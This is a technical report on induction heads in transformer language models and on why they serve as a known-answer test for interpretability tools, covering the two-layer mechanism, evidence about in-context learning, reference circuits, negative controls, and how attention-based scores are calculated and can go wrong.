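# Induction heads as a test case for interpretability tools

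## What an induction head is, and what it means to test a tool on one

An induction head is a component of a language model that continues repeated patterns. If a document mentions "Priya Raman" and "Priya" comes up again later, an induction head raises the probability that the next word is "Raman". It does the same with strings of nonsense, so the model doesn't need to have seen the two words together in training. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) named these components in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* and worked out how they operate in very small models.

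That work belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to explain a model's behaviour from the computations inside it. Researchers have many tools for locating the parts of a model that produce a given behaviour, but for most behaviours they have no agreed explanation to check a tool's results against. So they often test a new tool on induction heads first, where they have a fairly good idea of what it should find.

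### The parts of a transformer

Induction heads occur in transformers, the type of neural network behind nearly all current language models. A transformer receives text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary of, typically, 50,000 entries or more. At each position it outputs a number, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns these logits into a probability for each possible next token by exponentiating them and dividing each result by the sum of the results. The loss at a position is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next. It is zero if the model was certain of the right token and about 10.8 if the model spread its probability evenly over 50,000 tokens.

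Between input and output, the model holds one vector for each position, and this running vector is the residual stream. It starts as an encoding of the token at that position. Each layer adds something to it, and after the last layer a final matrix converts it into logits. A standard layer has an attention part, which moves information between positions, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which works on each position separately. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write the stream after layer ℓ as

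h_ℓ = h_0 + (Attn_1 + MLP_1) + … + (Attn_ℓ + MLP_ℓ)

which is the starting vector plus everything that any layer has written so far (they leave out a normalisation step). Because the contributions simply add up, it makes sense to talk about what a single component contributed, or to take that contribution away.

The attention part of a layer consists of several attention heads running in parallel. GPT-2 small, a 124-million-parameter model that OpenAI released in 2019 and that interpretability researchers still use constantly, has 12 heads in each of its 12 layers. A head computes a query from the vector at the current position, and a key from the vector at every position up to and including the current one. The dot product of the query with each key gives a score, and a softmax turns the scores into attention weights that sum to one. The head then averages a further set of vectors, the values,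 using those weights, multiplies the result by an output matrix and adds it to the stream at the current position. If x_i is the stream at position i, then up to a scaling factor

attention from i to j: A_ij = softmax over j of (x_iᵀ W_Qᵀ W_K x_j)

output at i: Σ_j A_ij W_O W_V x_j

Elhage and colleagues pointed out the two matrix products in these lines. The query-key product determines where the head attends, and the output-value product determines what effect a token has once the head attends to it. One can study the two separately, and most of what follows about induction heads concerns what each product has to do.

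### The mechanism on one short sequence

In the sequence A B C D A B, each letter stands for one token. If the pattern holds, the next token is C. Together, two heads in different layers produce that prediction.

The previous-token head is in the earlier layer. At each position, it attends to the previous position and writes information about that position's token into the residual stream.

| Position | Token | Information the previous-token head adds |
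|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | none (nothing comes before) |
| 2 | B | the token before this was A |
| 3 | C | the token before this was B |
| 4 | D | the token before this was C |
| 5 | A | the token before this was D |
| 6 | B | the token before this was A |

The induction head is in a later layer. At position 6, its query encodes the current token, B. Its keys encode the added information in the right-hand column, not the tokens themselves. The query therefore matches the key at position 3, where the added information is "the token before this was B", and most of the attention goes there. The token at position 3 is C, and the output-value part of the head turns attention to C into a higher logit for C.

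The same thing happens one step earlier, when the second A matches position 2 and the head raises the predicted probability of B. None of the tokens at positions 1 to 4 has occurred before, so there is no match. In the models that Elhage and colleagues examined, the head then attends to a special token at the start of the text and has little effect.

The shift by one position matters because a head that attended from the second B to the first B would only copy B again, although that match would be easier to make.

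*One-layer transformers fail to solve the induction heads task* (Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky, 2024) defines the task as outputting, for each token, whatever followed its most recent earlier occurrence, or a blank symbol if there was none. The words "most recent" determine the output when B has occurred twice before with different successors, a case the letters above leave open. The task is defined precisely enough that one can construct a network for it by hand, and *The Transformer Cookbook* (2025), a collection of such constructions, includes a recipe. Theoretical papers sometimes use "induction head" for the whole task or the whole network. In this report, it means the single later-layer head, and "induction circuit" means that head, the previous-token head and the connections between them.

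### Why the mechanism needs two layers

In the first layer, the key at position 3 can depend only on the token C and its position, because no head has yet moved anything. The query for B has nothing to match. Only after an earlier head has written to the stream can a later head's keys contain information about a neighbouring token. Elhage and colleagues call this K-composition, since the earlier head's output enters the later head through its keys. (An earlier head can also feed a later one's queries or values, which gives Q-composition and V-composition.)

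One-layer models instead learn "skip-trigrams", which are rules about three tokens where the first may appear well before the other two. For example, if "keep" appeared earlier and the current token is "in", the model raises the probability of "mind". These rules come from training statistics, and they are crude. A head that raises the probability of both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay" must also raise that of "keep … in bay", because where it attends and what it copies are determined separately. Many one-layer heads copy tokens from earlier in the text, but only to places where those tokens would be plausible anyway.

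Sanford and colleagues prove a lower bound on the size of a one-layer transformer that can do the induction task. Their proof uses a game in which Alice holds k bits, Bob wants one particular bit, and only Alice may send a message. Since she does not know which bit Bob wants, she has to send at least k bits. The game becomes an induction task if Alice's bits are written into every second position of a sequence, a marker is put just before the bit Bob wants, and the sequence ends with the same marker. The correct output at the end is then Bob's bit. In a one-layer transformer, everything that reaches the last position from Alice's tokens passes through the heads' weighted averages. Writing those down takes on the order of h × m × p bits, where h is the number of heads, m the dimension of the vectors and p the bits of numerical precision. So h × m × p has to grow at least in proportion to k,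 and therefore to the length of the sequence. With two layers, a constant number of heads and dimensions is enough, with precision growing as the logarithm of the length.

This result is about scaling, so it is limited evidence about real models. For one layer of GPT-2 small's width, the product of 12 heads, 768 dimensions and 16 bits per number is roughly 147,000, while the maximum text length is 1,024 tokens. The theorem therefore hardly rules out induction in a single layer of that size. The reasons to think one-layer models do not learn induction are mostly empirical. Elhage and colleagues found induction heads only in models with at least two attention layers, and Sanford and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which one-layer models were hard to train on the task while two-layer models succeeded.

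The evidence for the two-head mechanism comes from a two-layer model without MLPs. For each pair of heads, Elhage and colleagues multiplied the earlier head's output-value matrix by the matrix through which the later head reads. They compared the size of the product with the sizes of the two factors and with what random matrices would give. One first-layer head, which mostly attended to the previous token, stood out as an input to the keys of several second-layer heads. They then ran the model on random tokens repeated three times, where knowledge of ordinary text could not help, and those second-layer heads attended where the theory predicted. The eigenvalues of those heads' matrices were also strongly positive, as expected if the query-key part matches a token with itself and the output-value part raises the token it reads. Together, these results are good evidence for the mechanism in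 that model, though some of the model's induction heads drew on more than the minimal circuit.

Larger models with MLPs are much harder to analyse through their weights. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022), therefore defined induction heads by their behaviour. On a repeated random sequence, an induction head attends to the token that followed the current token's earlier occurrence and raises that token's logit. They also hypothesised that these heads account for most of in-context learning, models' general tendency to predict better as they see more of a text, but they graded their evidence for this in large models as only correlational. Testing a tool requires only the narrower claim about copying.

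### The problem with an unexplained behaviour

If a new tool reports that eleven heads produce some behaviour that nobody has explained, we can't tell from the list alone whether the tool is right. The method might return about eleven heads whatever the model is doing, or the code might have a bug, such as a wrongly transposed matrix.

Elhage and colleagues had a similar problem. After publication, they found a bug in a library they had written to speed up their matrix calculations. The library reordered the factors of a product, a shortcut that is valid for traces and eigenvalues but not for the measure of size to which they had applied it. The original diagram of which heads feed into which others showed a single, very clean link from the previous-token head to the induction heads. The corrected diagram kept that link and added others, including a connection from two of the induction heads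 to a head that attends to the last several tokens. The bug was part of the reason the model had appeared to contain almost no other composition.

This case shows a weakness in testing tools on induction heads. The faulty calculation happened to respond very strongly to the link between a previous-token head and an induction head, while filtering out other kinds of links. A researcher who checked it against the textbook circuit would have seen the right answer and been reassured. Comparing the fast calculation with the slow one on a few small matrices would have exposed the error.

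A tool can also mislead when its code is correct. Many attribution tools use gradients, which measure how much the output would change if an input changed very slightly. When an induction head puts nearly all its attention on C, the softmax is saturated, so a slight change to the key at that position hardly alters the attention weights. As Elhage and colleagues point out, a gradient method may then give little credit to the first B in the worked sequence, even though the head would not have attended to C without it. A researcher can see that this is wrong for induction, but for a behaviour whose mechanism is unknown, the same output would look like a discovery that the preceding token does not matter.

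A faithfulness score measures how much of a model's behaviour remains after switching off everything outside the circuit a tool proposes. Computing it doesn't require knowing the mechanism, but Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* that, of two circuits of equal size, the one that reproduces the model's behaviour less well can score higher. Switching off the rest of the model changes the conditions under which the remaining parts operate, and a circuit can score well by suiting the altered conditions. Barez and colleagues also complain that researchers often omit simple baselines and reward explanations that persuade people over ones faithful to the model.

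### Controls, and three different questions

Laboratory sciences test their tools with controls. A positive control is a case where researchers already know the effect is present, so a working tool should report it. A negative control is a case where they know the effect is absent, so the tool should report nothing. Neither control is very informative alone, because a program that printed "induction head found" on every input would pass any positive control, and one that never printed anything would pass any negative control.

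In a well-known failure of a negative control, neuroscientists in 2009 showed a dead salmon photographs of people in social situations while it lay in a brain scanner, and the standard analysis of the day found brain regions that appeared to respond. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) collects similar results for neural networks, in which feature attribution, probing, sparse autoencoders and circuit discovery have all produced plausible explanations of networks with random weights. In the paper's own small demonstration, a classifier trained on the internal vectors of a randomly initialised language model predicted the sentiment of film reviews with non-trivial accuracy. The language model had learned nothing, but its random transformations still passed along information from the words. The paper proposes running the same analysis on a randomised copy of the network and counting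 only results that exceed those from the copy.

A negative control must lack the specific effect being tested. A one-layer model is a reasonable negative control for the full induction mechanism, but not for copying alone. Elhage and colleagues found that, by one summary measure, 10 of the 12 heads in their one-layer model were copying heads, so detecting copying in that model would not be a false positive.

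It also helps to separate three questions that a single test run tends to blur. The first is whether the code does what its author thinks it does. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (Huang, 2026) describes code that was meant to remove one head but removed a mixture of several. The second is whether the method, correctly coded, finds what is there. The third is whether it will do so on other models and other behaviours.

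*Attention as a Routing Graph* (2026) presents a tool that extracts a circuit from a single run of the model. On induction prompts in GPT-2 small, removing the extracted heads did more damage than removing random ones in all 100 examples. The extracted set nearly always included certain well-known previous-token and induction heads, but it included heads from later layers only sometimes, and the paper does not claim to recover the whole textbook circuit. The same comparison failed on 19 of 100 induction examples in GPT-2 medium and on 11 of 100 in a Pythia model (from a family of openly available research models). Testing the tool on induction therefore showed that it was less reliable in other models before anyone had tried it on a behaviour without a known answer.

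### Why induction in particular

Other known behaviours could serve as the positive control, but induction is convenient largely because the prediction is so specific. If the input is 50 random tokens repeated once, the token at position 60 last appeared at position 10, so an induction head should attend to position 11 and raise the probability of the token there. A researcher can write down the expected result for every position before running anything.

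A random number generator can supply unlimited test text. On ordinary prose, a head might attend to a likely next word simply because the word is likely, so Olsson and colleagues chose random sequences to rule out that explanation. The loss provides a further check. When tokens are drawn evenly from a vocabulary of 50,000, no model can average below 10.8 nats on the first copy of the sequence, but a model with working induction heads can do far better on the second. Random text without the repetition serves as a negative control.

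The experiments are also small enough that researchers have little excuse for skipping the controls. *Attention as a Routing Graph* reports that its extraction and check take about a dozen runs of the model, compared with 145 for testing every head in GPT-2 small one at a time. Huang reran an entire study of that model, including controls, in 199 seconds on one computer without a graphics processor.

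Researchers have also found induction heads nearly everywhere they have looked. Olsson and colleagues drew on 34 transformers and more than 50,000 head removals. *Spectral Probe-Circuits* (2026), which proposes a method for finding heads, repeats its induction result in models of about a billion parameters. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) lists the five strongest induction heads in each of four models, ranked by their attention on repeated random blocks. For GPT-2 small these are L5H1 (layer 5, head 1, counting from zero), L5H5, L6H9, L7H2 and L7H10. The list omits L5H8, one of the familiar heads that *Attention as a Routing Graph* recovers almost every time, so whether a tool that returned L5H8 was counted as correct would depend on which list it was scored against.

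## Choosing the reference circuit, the model and the controls

Besides induction, researchers regularly test their tools on indirect object identification and greater-than, two behaviours of GPT-2 small, and on short programs compiled into the weights of a transformer. Researchers came to know these reference circuits in different ways, which affects what to conclude when a tool's result doesn't match the reference.

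### The usual reference circuits

The compiled programs come from Tracr, a compiler that turns a short program, such as one that reverses a sequence, into the weights of a transformer that carries it out. The correct circuit is known because the compiler put every part in place, so a tool that misses a part is wrong. But because the weights weren't learned, they lack the redundancy and clutter of a trained network, and a tool may do well on them and still fail on a real model.

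Indirect object identification (IOI) means completing "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) traced how GPT-2 small does this, working backwards from the output. They ran the model on such a sentence but replaced one head's output along a chosen route with its output on a matching sentence about three unrelated people. If the model's preference for "Mary" over "John" fell sharply, the route mattered, and they then looked for the heads that fed into it. This technique, called path patching, led them to 26 heads. Roughly, some heads detect that "John" occurs twice, others steer the final heads away from "John", and the final heads copy the remaining name.

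With the other attention heads averaged out, these 26 heads reach 87% of the full model's logit difference between the two names. But when Wang and colleagues removed all the main name-copying heads, the logit difference fell by only 5%, because other heads took over. They also searched for sets of heads whose removal affected the circuit and the full model differently. The worst set left a gap of 3.09 between the logit differences of the circuit and the full model, which is large given that the intact model's logit difference is 3.56. So a tool that reports a head not on the list may well be right.

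Two of the 26 heads are induction heads by the usual test on random tokens, though in these sentences later heads use their output mainly to locate where "John" first appeared. IOI is therefore a useful next test after induction, but not fully independent of it.

In the greater-than task, the model has to continue "The war lasted from the year 1973 to the year 19" with a two-digit number above 73. Hanna and colleagues described a circuit for this task in 2023. As with IOI, they had to discover the circuit in a trained model.

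*Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues, 2024) applies the same three tests to all of these circuits. Equivalence requires the circuit alone to do better than the full model on about as many examples as it does worse. Independence requires that, once the circuit is removed, the remaining model's performance on an example is statistically unrelated to the full model's. Minimality requires every connection in the circuit to matter more than connections on a random path added for comparison.

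| Circuit | Where the answer comes from | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two Tracr programs | The compiler | pass | pass | pass |
| Induction | Weights and interventions in trained models | fail | pass | pass |
| IOI | Interventions in GPT-2 small | fail | fail | fail |
| Greater-than | Discovery in GPT-2 small | fail | fail | fail |

Each test assumes that the circuit is ideal and looks for evidence against that, so a pass means only that there was not enough evidence to reject the assumption, which can happen when there are too few examples. The failures are also less serious than they seem, since Shi and colleagues found that the circuits from trained models were far better than random subnetworks. Still, the ordering is plausible. Of the circuits that training produced, the induction circuit is the best supported in this comparison, though on its own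 it does not match the full model.

The disadvantage of induction is that its test text, strings of repeated random tokens, is nothing like what people write. IOI sentences come from 15 templates, but they are at least English. A tool that works on induction has therefore been shown to work on a natural mechanism, but only with artificial text.

### Which claim about induction heads a test needs

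Olsson and colleagues' hypothesis that induction heads account for most in-context learning has much weaker support than the narrower claim that these heads continue repeated patterns. Olsson and colleagues measured in-context learning as the drop in a model's loss between the 50th and 500th tokens of a text.

"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" gives six lines of evidence linking induction heads to in-context learning, starting with timing. Induction heads form abruptly between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion tokens into training. In the same window, the reduction in loss from additional context rises from less than 0.15 nats (the unit of loss with natural logarithms) to about 0.4, then stays there. The change is visible as a bump in the training loss and does not occur in one-layer models.

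The next line of evidence comes from changing the architecture. Olsson and colleagues let each head blend the key at a position with the key one position earlier:

k_j becomes σ(α) k_j + (1 − σ(α)) k_{j−1}

Training sets α separately for each head, and σ converts it to a number between 0 and 1. This change lets a head match on the preceding token without help from an earlier layer. If induction drives in-context learning, one-layer models with the change should acquire in-context learning, and they did. Models with two or more layers acquired it earlier in training than they do without the change.

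Olsson and colleagues considered ablation their strongest evidence. In small models without MLPs, nearly all in-context learning seems to come from the induction heads, and removing them greatly reduces it. They ran no ablations on their full-scale models, which had up to 13 billion parameters. They relied there partly on examples, such as a head that copies random tokens and also attends to matching words across English, French and German. They also argued that the known mechanism could extend from identical tokens to similar ones, and that their measurements look much the same in small and large models. They acknowledged a rival explanation, which is that other heads that combine information across layers may form in the same period of training and could matter more in a large model.

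Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Without Copying*, tested the hypothesis by changing the training loss. They trained two models with a billion parameters each on 40 billion tokens each. They trained one normally. For the other, called Hapax, they left a token out of the loss whenever it and the token before it had already appeared together in the same context window. This excluded 31.7% of all tokens from the loss. Hapax still received these tokens as input, but predicting them correctly did not lower its loss.

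Hapax was much worse at copying than the ordinary model, as intended. Its accuracy on repeated strings of 25 random tokens was 66% lower in relative terms. On tasks where the answer is in the prompt, the two models differed significantly on 24, and Hapax did worse on 23 of them. But on tasks where the model has to produce something new, such as a country's capital after a few examples with other countries, they differed significantly on 21, and Hapax did better on 13.

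Accuracy on individual tasks changed widely in both directions, which the average doesn't show. It rose from 29.6% to 42.3% on capitals and fell from 64.1% to 15.8% on classifying sentiment. Some of these tasks have few possible answers, so the right one often appears among the examples and a model can gain by copying it. When Şahin and colleagues used only examples that did not contain the answer, the difference was significant on 25 tasks, and Hapax did better on 24 of them.

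A stricter version, which also excluded pairs that were merely similar to earlier ones, gave weaker results. It removed 52.5% of tokens from the loss. The resulting model did worse than the ordinary model on 18 of 24 tasks, but better on 16 of 29 when the answer was kept out of the examples. It is hard to know how much of this is due to suppressed copying, since the model learned from fewer than half of its tokens.

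Hapax also didn't lose its induction heads entirely. A head's prefix-matching score is its average attention, on repeated text, to the token that followed the current token's earlier occurrence. The ten highest-scoring heads averaged 61% in the ordinary model and 40% in Hapax, where one head still scored close to 100%. The experiment therefore cannot show that in-context learning would develop without induction heads. But it is decent evidence that a model, at least at this size, doesn't have to become good at copying before it can learn in context.

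The disagreement with Olsson and colleagues is partly about what to measure. They compare a model's loss at the 500th token with its loss at the 50th. Hapax did badly by this measure, because its loss over text in general was higher at the 500th token. But on tokens that induction cannot predict, Hapax gained slightly more from context than the ordinary model did. Ordinary text is so repetitive that the loss measure seems to reflect mostly copying.

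The dispute over how much in-context learning induction heads account for doesn't affect a tool test on repeated random tokens, because the expected answer is the same either way. If the positive control were instead translation from a few examples, and the tool found no induction heads at work, it would be unclear whether the tool or the hypothesis was wrong.

### What a larger model adds and costs

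Among trained models, the two-layer attention-only model comes closest to the certainty of a compiled program. Researchers have read the induction mechanism from its weights, and little else in the model could produce in-context learning. The only other candidate Olsson and colleagues could think of was plain copying heads, which one-layer models also have without the same gain in in-context learning. But nobody uses such a model outside research, and it has no MLPs, so testing a tool on it doesn't show how well the tool handles them.

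GPT-2 small has MLPs, 144 heads and several other circuits that researchers have studied, so a tool can be tested on induction and then on IOI in the same network. However, the correct induction circuit is less certain. Olsson and colleagues saw signs of a second mechanism in GPT-2, in which an earlier head attends to the previous copy of the current token and retrieves its position. The induction head then shifts that position forward by one and attends there. This mechanism passes the crucial information through the query and needs no previous-token head. A tool that reported it would score lower against the textbook circuit even if it had described the model correctly.

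*Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) points out that the usual methods average their scores over a whole dataset and return a single circuit, without checking that every example uses the same mechanism. If some GPT-2 heads match through keys and others through queries, or if the balance varies between inputs, an averaged circuit will hide these differences.

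Heads also seem to interact more as models grow. *Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026), which traces heads to the training examples that shaped them, compares shifts in induction scores across all the heads of two Pythia models. In the 14-million-parameter model, the scores mostly moved in the same direction, but in the 160-million-parameter model, some heads became much weaker while others became stronger, as if to compensate. If heads can compensate for one another, there may be no single correct list of heads.

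For larger models, researchers generally have to establish the reference circuit themselves. *ObserverBench* (2026) does this in a model with 784 heads by ranking all of them by attention on one set of prompts, ablating the top 32 on another set, and choosing eight heads spread over six layers. On a further set of prompts, removing these eight did more damage than removing comparison heads. This is good evidence that the eight matter, but heads with a low attention rank were never considered, so the list may omit others that matter too. It is therefore suitable for checking whether a tool finds these eight heads, but much less suitable for counting the tool's false positives.

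A positive control that works in one model can fail in another. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) describes a control that removes a direction from a model's internal vectors that should matter for predicting a particular word. Removing it should therefore harm that prediction more than others. It always did in two layers of a Pythia model with 160 million parameters. In one layer of the 410-million-parameter version, it had the opposite effect for 93% of the features tested, and the study used the control only where it behaved as expected. The equivalent precaution for induction is to confirm, before running any tool, that the model predicts the second copy of a random sequence far better than the first.

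It therefore makes sense to start with a small model. If a tool's result contradicts the textbook account of a two-layer model, the tool is probably wrong. In a model with several billion parameters, the textbook account could just as easily be wrong.

### Negative controls, and how each can go wrong

No single negative control covers every way a tool might produce a false result, because each one keeps part of the original experiment and removes another.

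| Control | What stays the same | What it rules out if the tool finds nothing |
|---|---|---|
| One-layer model | Type of text, ordinary copying heads | The tool mistakes any copying for induction |
| Checkpoint from before the heads form | Architecture, training data, early word statistics | The result reflects something the model learned earlier |
| Text without repeats | The trained model and its induction heads | The tool picks the same heads on any input |
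| Scrambled weights | Architecture, input text | The architecture, the text or the tool creates the result |
| Matched non-induction heads | Model, text, depth in the network | Any heads in those layers would give the same result |

The one-layer control depends on the model having a standard architecture. The blended keys that Olsson and colleagues introduced give a single layer access to the preceding token, so a one-layer model with a similar feature might do induction, and a tool that reported it would then be correct.

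An early checkpoint is in some ways a better control, because it is the same network with the same training history up to that point, but one from the right moment can be hard to find. *Spectral Probe-Circuits* reports that five induction heads appeared between steps 800 and 1,000 in a 124-million-parameter model. If the developers saved checkpoints only every thousand steps, the last one before that window would be the untrained network.

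A checkpoint from just before the window may not be entirely free of induction behaviour either. Şahin and colleagues took the output of a layer containing previous-token heads from a partly trained model and inserted it into the untrained version. The highest prefix-matching score among the untrained heads rose from 0.076 to 0.122, and the heads that responded most were among the strongest induction heads at the end of training. Some heads apparently tend towards induction because of their random starting weights, once information about preceding tokens is available, so a faint signal reported by a tool at this stage may be real.

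For text without repeats, it is better to draw random tokens without replacement. If someone draws 100 tokens with replacement from a vocabulary of 50,000, about one sequence in ten will contain a repeat. Shuffling the second copy of a repeated sequence does not work, because every token in it has still occurred before. An induction head will attend to the token that followed the earlier occurrence and raise its probability, even though that prediction is now wrong. Olsson and colleagues saw the same effect in ordinary text. Once induction heads had formed, their models became worse at predicting "Potter" after "Mrs" in a passage where "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" twice. For natural sentences, a good control is to replace the repeated name with a new one and keep the grammar intact, as Wang and colleagues did.

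The main decision in a control with randomised weights is which weights to randomise. Randomising all of them tests whether the result depends on training at all. Keeping the trained token vectors and randomising the rest tests whether those vectors are enough to produce the result. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* adds other options, such as resetting one block of layers at a time.

Recent studies have tested tools on randomised networks, with mixed results. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) examines sparse autoencoders, which re-express a model's internal vectors as combinations of a few features from a large learned set. A language model described each feature, and each description was scored on how well it predicted where the feature was active. Trained and randomised transformers had similar scores, and both were far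 from a control designed to perform at chance. The method in *The Signs Were Always There* (2026), which looks for features in individual dimensions of a model, largely passed this test. With random weights, none of 175 candidate features met its threshold in two models, and 11 did in a third. A related check randomises part of the tool instead of the network. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), autoencoders with frozen parts came fairly close to fully trained ones on several measures.

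Scores from scrambled networks can also be well above theoretical chance. In *The Signs Were Always There*, the random models averaged between 0.60 and 0.68, where guessing gives 0.50. The untrained model of Şahin and colleagues shows the same gap for induction. A head that spread its attention evenly would have a prefix-matching score of about 0.03 on their sequences, but the best untrained head reached 0.076, because the highest of many random scores will be well above the average. If a tool reports its top-ranked heads, those heads need to score higher than the best untrained head.

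Matched control heads address the narrower worry that removing any few heads from the same part of the model would have done similar damage. The quality of this control depends on which properties the researcher matches. Huang draws control heads from the same layers as the candidate heads. *ObserverBench* matches each candidate with a head from the same layer that also shares its keys and values, has a similar-sized output and scores low on induction. It chooses the control heads without considering the effect of removing them, which is essential because picking heads that do nothing would guarantee a favourable comparison.

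Hapax suggests a more demanding version of this control. Of its ten heads with the highest prefix-matching scores, six lower the probability of the correct token. Training probably caused this. Where a token had appeared before, the loss counted only cases where something new followed it, so the model did better by giving repetition a lower probability. These heads attend exactly as induction heads do but have the opposite effect on the output, so a tool that labels them induction heads has detected only the attention pattern.

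## Finding the heads from their attention patterns

Researchers usually find induction heads in a trained model by giving it a block of random tokens followed by the same block again, then looking at where each head attends during the second copy. The test needs one run of the model and a few lines of code, but it is easy to get slightly wrong, and a wrong version can still return a plausible list of heads.

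### The repeated-token test

The procedure has five steps.

1. Draw T different tokens at random from the model's vocabulary.
2. Write the block twice, with a start-of-text token in front.
3. Run the model and save each head's attention matrix, in which the entry A(i, j) is the weight that position i gives to position j.
4. For each head, average the weights from every token in the second copy to the token that followed its earlier occurrence.
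5. Repeat with new random blocks and average the results.

Step 4 gives the prefix-matching score. Suppose the positions run from 1 to 2T, not counting the start token. The current token's earlier occurrence is then T positions back, and the token after that occurrence is T − 1 positions back. So

prefix-matching score = (1/T) Σ A(i, i − (T − 1)), summed over i from T + 1 to 2T

In A B C D A B C D, T is 4, so the offset that matters is 3.

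| Position in second copy | Offset 1: previous token | Offset 4 (T): earlier copy | Offset 3 (T − 1): induction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 (A) | 4 (D) | 1 (A) | 2 (B) |
| 6 (B) | 5 (A) | 2 (B) | 3 (C) |
| 7 (C) | 6 (B) | 3 (C) | 4 (D) |
| 8 (D) | 7 (C) | 4 (D) | 5 (A) |

A head that gave weights of 0.9, 0.8, 0.9 and 0.6 to the positions in the last column would score 0.8. The target in the bottom row is correctly in the second copy, because the token that followed the first D was the second A.

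The other two offsets identify other kinds of head from the same run. A head with a high average at offset T is a duplicate-token head, which attends to the earlier copy of the current token. A head with a high average at offset 1 is a previous-token head. The *Exploratory Analysis Demo*, a tutorial for the interpretability library TransformerLens, computes all three averages for GPT-2 small with T = 100. Head L2H2, for example, averages 0.482 at offset 1 and 0.002 at the induction offset.

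To judge whether a score is high, it helps to know what a head would get without looking for repeats at all. If a head spreads its attention evenly, position i gives each available position a weight of 1/i, so the score is

(1/T) × (1/(T + 1) + 1/(T + 2) + … + 1/(2T)) ≈ (ln 2)/T

The even-attention score is about 0.014 for T = 50, with or without the start token, and about 0.007 for T = 100. Small details of the code matter when scores are this low. For T = 100, the tutorial averages the whole diagonal of the matrix at offset T − 1, which has 101 entries, not 100. The extra entry is the weight from the last token of the first copy to the first token, where no induction is possible. A head that always attends to the first token can gain up to 0.01 from this entry, which is more than the even-attention score.

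Researchers also differ in how many times they repeat the block. Olsson and colleagues used 25 random tokens, wrote them four times after a start token, and averaged over 10 examples. Bansal, Gopalakrishnan and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking the Role of Scale for In-Context Learning*, adapted the test to the 66-billion-parameter model OPT-66B. They also used four copies, but with 100 sequences and blocks of 25 to 223 tokens.

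With four copies, a token in the last copy has three correct targets, one for each earlier occurrence. Taken literally, the score Olsson and colleagues describe is the average of the individual weights on all correct targets. A head's weights at each position sum to 1, so for each token of the block, even a perfect head has a total weight of 3 across the last three copies to spread over 1 + 2 + 3 = 6 targets, and it scores 0.5. Bansal and colleagues instead add up the weights on all correct targets at each position before averaging, which gives the same head a score of 1. A cut-off chosen for one version would therefore be wrong for the other.

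### The copying score

The prefix-matching score shows where a head attends, but not what it then does to the output. For that, Olsson and colleagues defined a copying score, which they measured on 25 random tokens without repetition. They took the vector that a head adds to the residual stream at each position and multiplied it by the model's final matrix. This gives the head's direct contribution ℓ_v to the logit of every token v. They then subtracted the mean contribution, because adding the same amount to every logit doesn't change the probabilities, and set negative values to zero:

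r_v = max(0, ℓ_v − mean of ℓ)

copying ratio = r for the attended token / sum of r over the tokens in the sample

Finally, they rescaled the ratio to run from −1, where the head raises only other tokens, to 1, where it raises only the token it attends to.

Anyone who reimplements this has to choose a denominator, because Olsson and colleagues give the ratio's maximum as 0.5, but the ratio as they describe it would reach 1. Perhaps their code counts the attended token twice. With either denominator, a head with no preference among the 25 tokens would score roughly −0.9, so a head that scores zero is already copying a good deal.

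Bansal and colleagues changed several of these details. They looked only at the token that receives the most attention, compared it only with tokens up to the current position, applied a softmax to the contributions first, and left the result on a scale from 0 to 1. Their copying scores work for ranking heads within OPT-66B but aren't comparable with scores from the original formula.

An induction head needs to score well on both prefix matching and copying. Selecting heads by copying alone would include ordinary copying heads. Prefix matching alone would also include heads that attend to the right token and then lower its logit, as six heads in Hapax do. The TransformerLens tutorial warns about these "anti-induction" heads.

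Two high scores don't show that a head copies when it has found a match, because the copying score comes from text without repeats and shows only that the head copies what it attends to in general. Measuring both on the same repeated text closes this gap. At each position in the second copy, one can measure how much the part of the head's output that comes from the correct target contributes to the logit of the correct next token. In a comment published with the paper by Olsson and colleagues, Tom Lieberum applied a criterion of this kind to publicly available models, using a long Harry Potter passage with its first paragraph repeated. In GPT-2 XL, the largest GPT-2 model, he found a head (L21H20) for which almost every token in the repeated paragraph attended to the token after its first occurrence.

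Some independent evidence suggests that the two scores measure what they should. In small models without MLPs, Olsson and colleagues compared them with quantities computed from the weights alone. The copying score correlated well with how positive the eigenvalues of a head's output-value matrix were.

For prefix matching, they measured how strongly each earlier head attends to the previous token. They then combined the matrices through which those heads feed the later head's keys, giving more weight to the stronger previous-token heads, and summed the eigenvalues of the result. A large positive sum means that the later head matches the current token with what previous-token heads have written. The sum also correlated well with the attention score, so in these models a high prefix-matching score is good evidence for the textbook mechanism. In models with MLPs, a high score alone doesn't show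 whether a head uses the textbook mechanism or the one in which an earlier head passes on the position of the previous copy.

### Off by one

An off-by-one error in the formula gives the score for a different kind of head. One developer reimplemented the test for GPT-2 small and announced that the code had recovered all five induction heads usually listed for that model. The developer later noticed that the formula used an offset of T instead of T − 1, so the code had been measuring attention to the earlier copy of the current token, which is where a duplicate-token head attends. After the correction, the same five heads had the five highest scores.

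It isn't clear why the wrong formula also returned the right heads, but these heads may put enough attention on the position next to their target to reach a top-ten list. The agreement with the published list made the error hard to see. The developer's automated tests had also passed, because they were based on the same misunderstanding. The developer noticed the mistake only when writing out an example for the documentation, because the explanation didn't match the code.

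The published definition contains a similar slip. Olsson and colleagues originally, and correctly, described prefix matching as attention to tokens that "were preceded by the current token". Since a correction in September 2022, the text has instead described attention to tokens that were followed by the current token. Under that wording, the second B in A B C D A B C D should attend to the first A, an offset of T + 1. The rest of the paper makes the intended meaning clear, and Bansal and colleagues use the correct neighbour in their pseudocode, but someone who implemented the sentence as written would measure attention to the wrong token.

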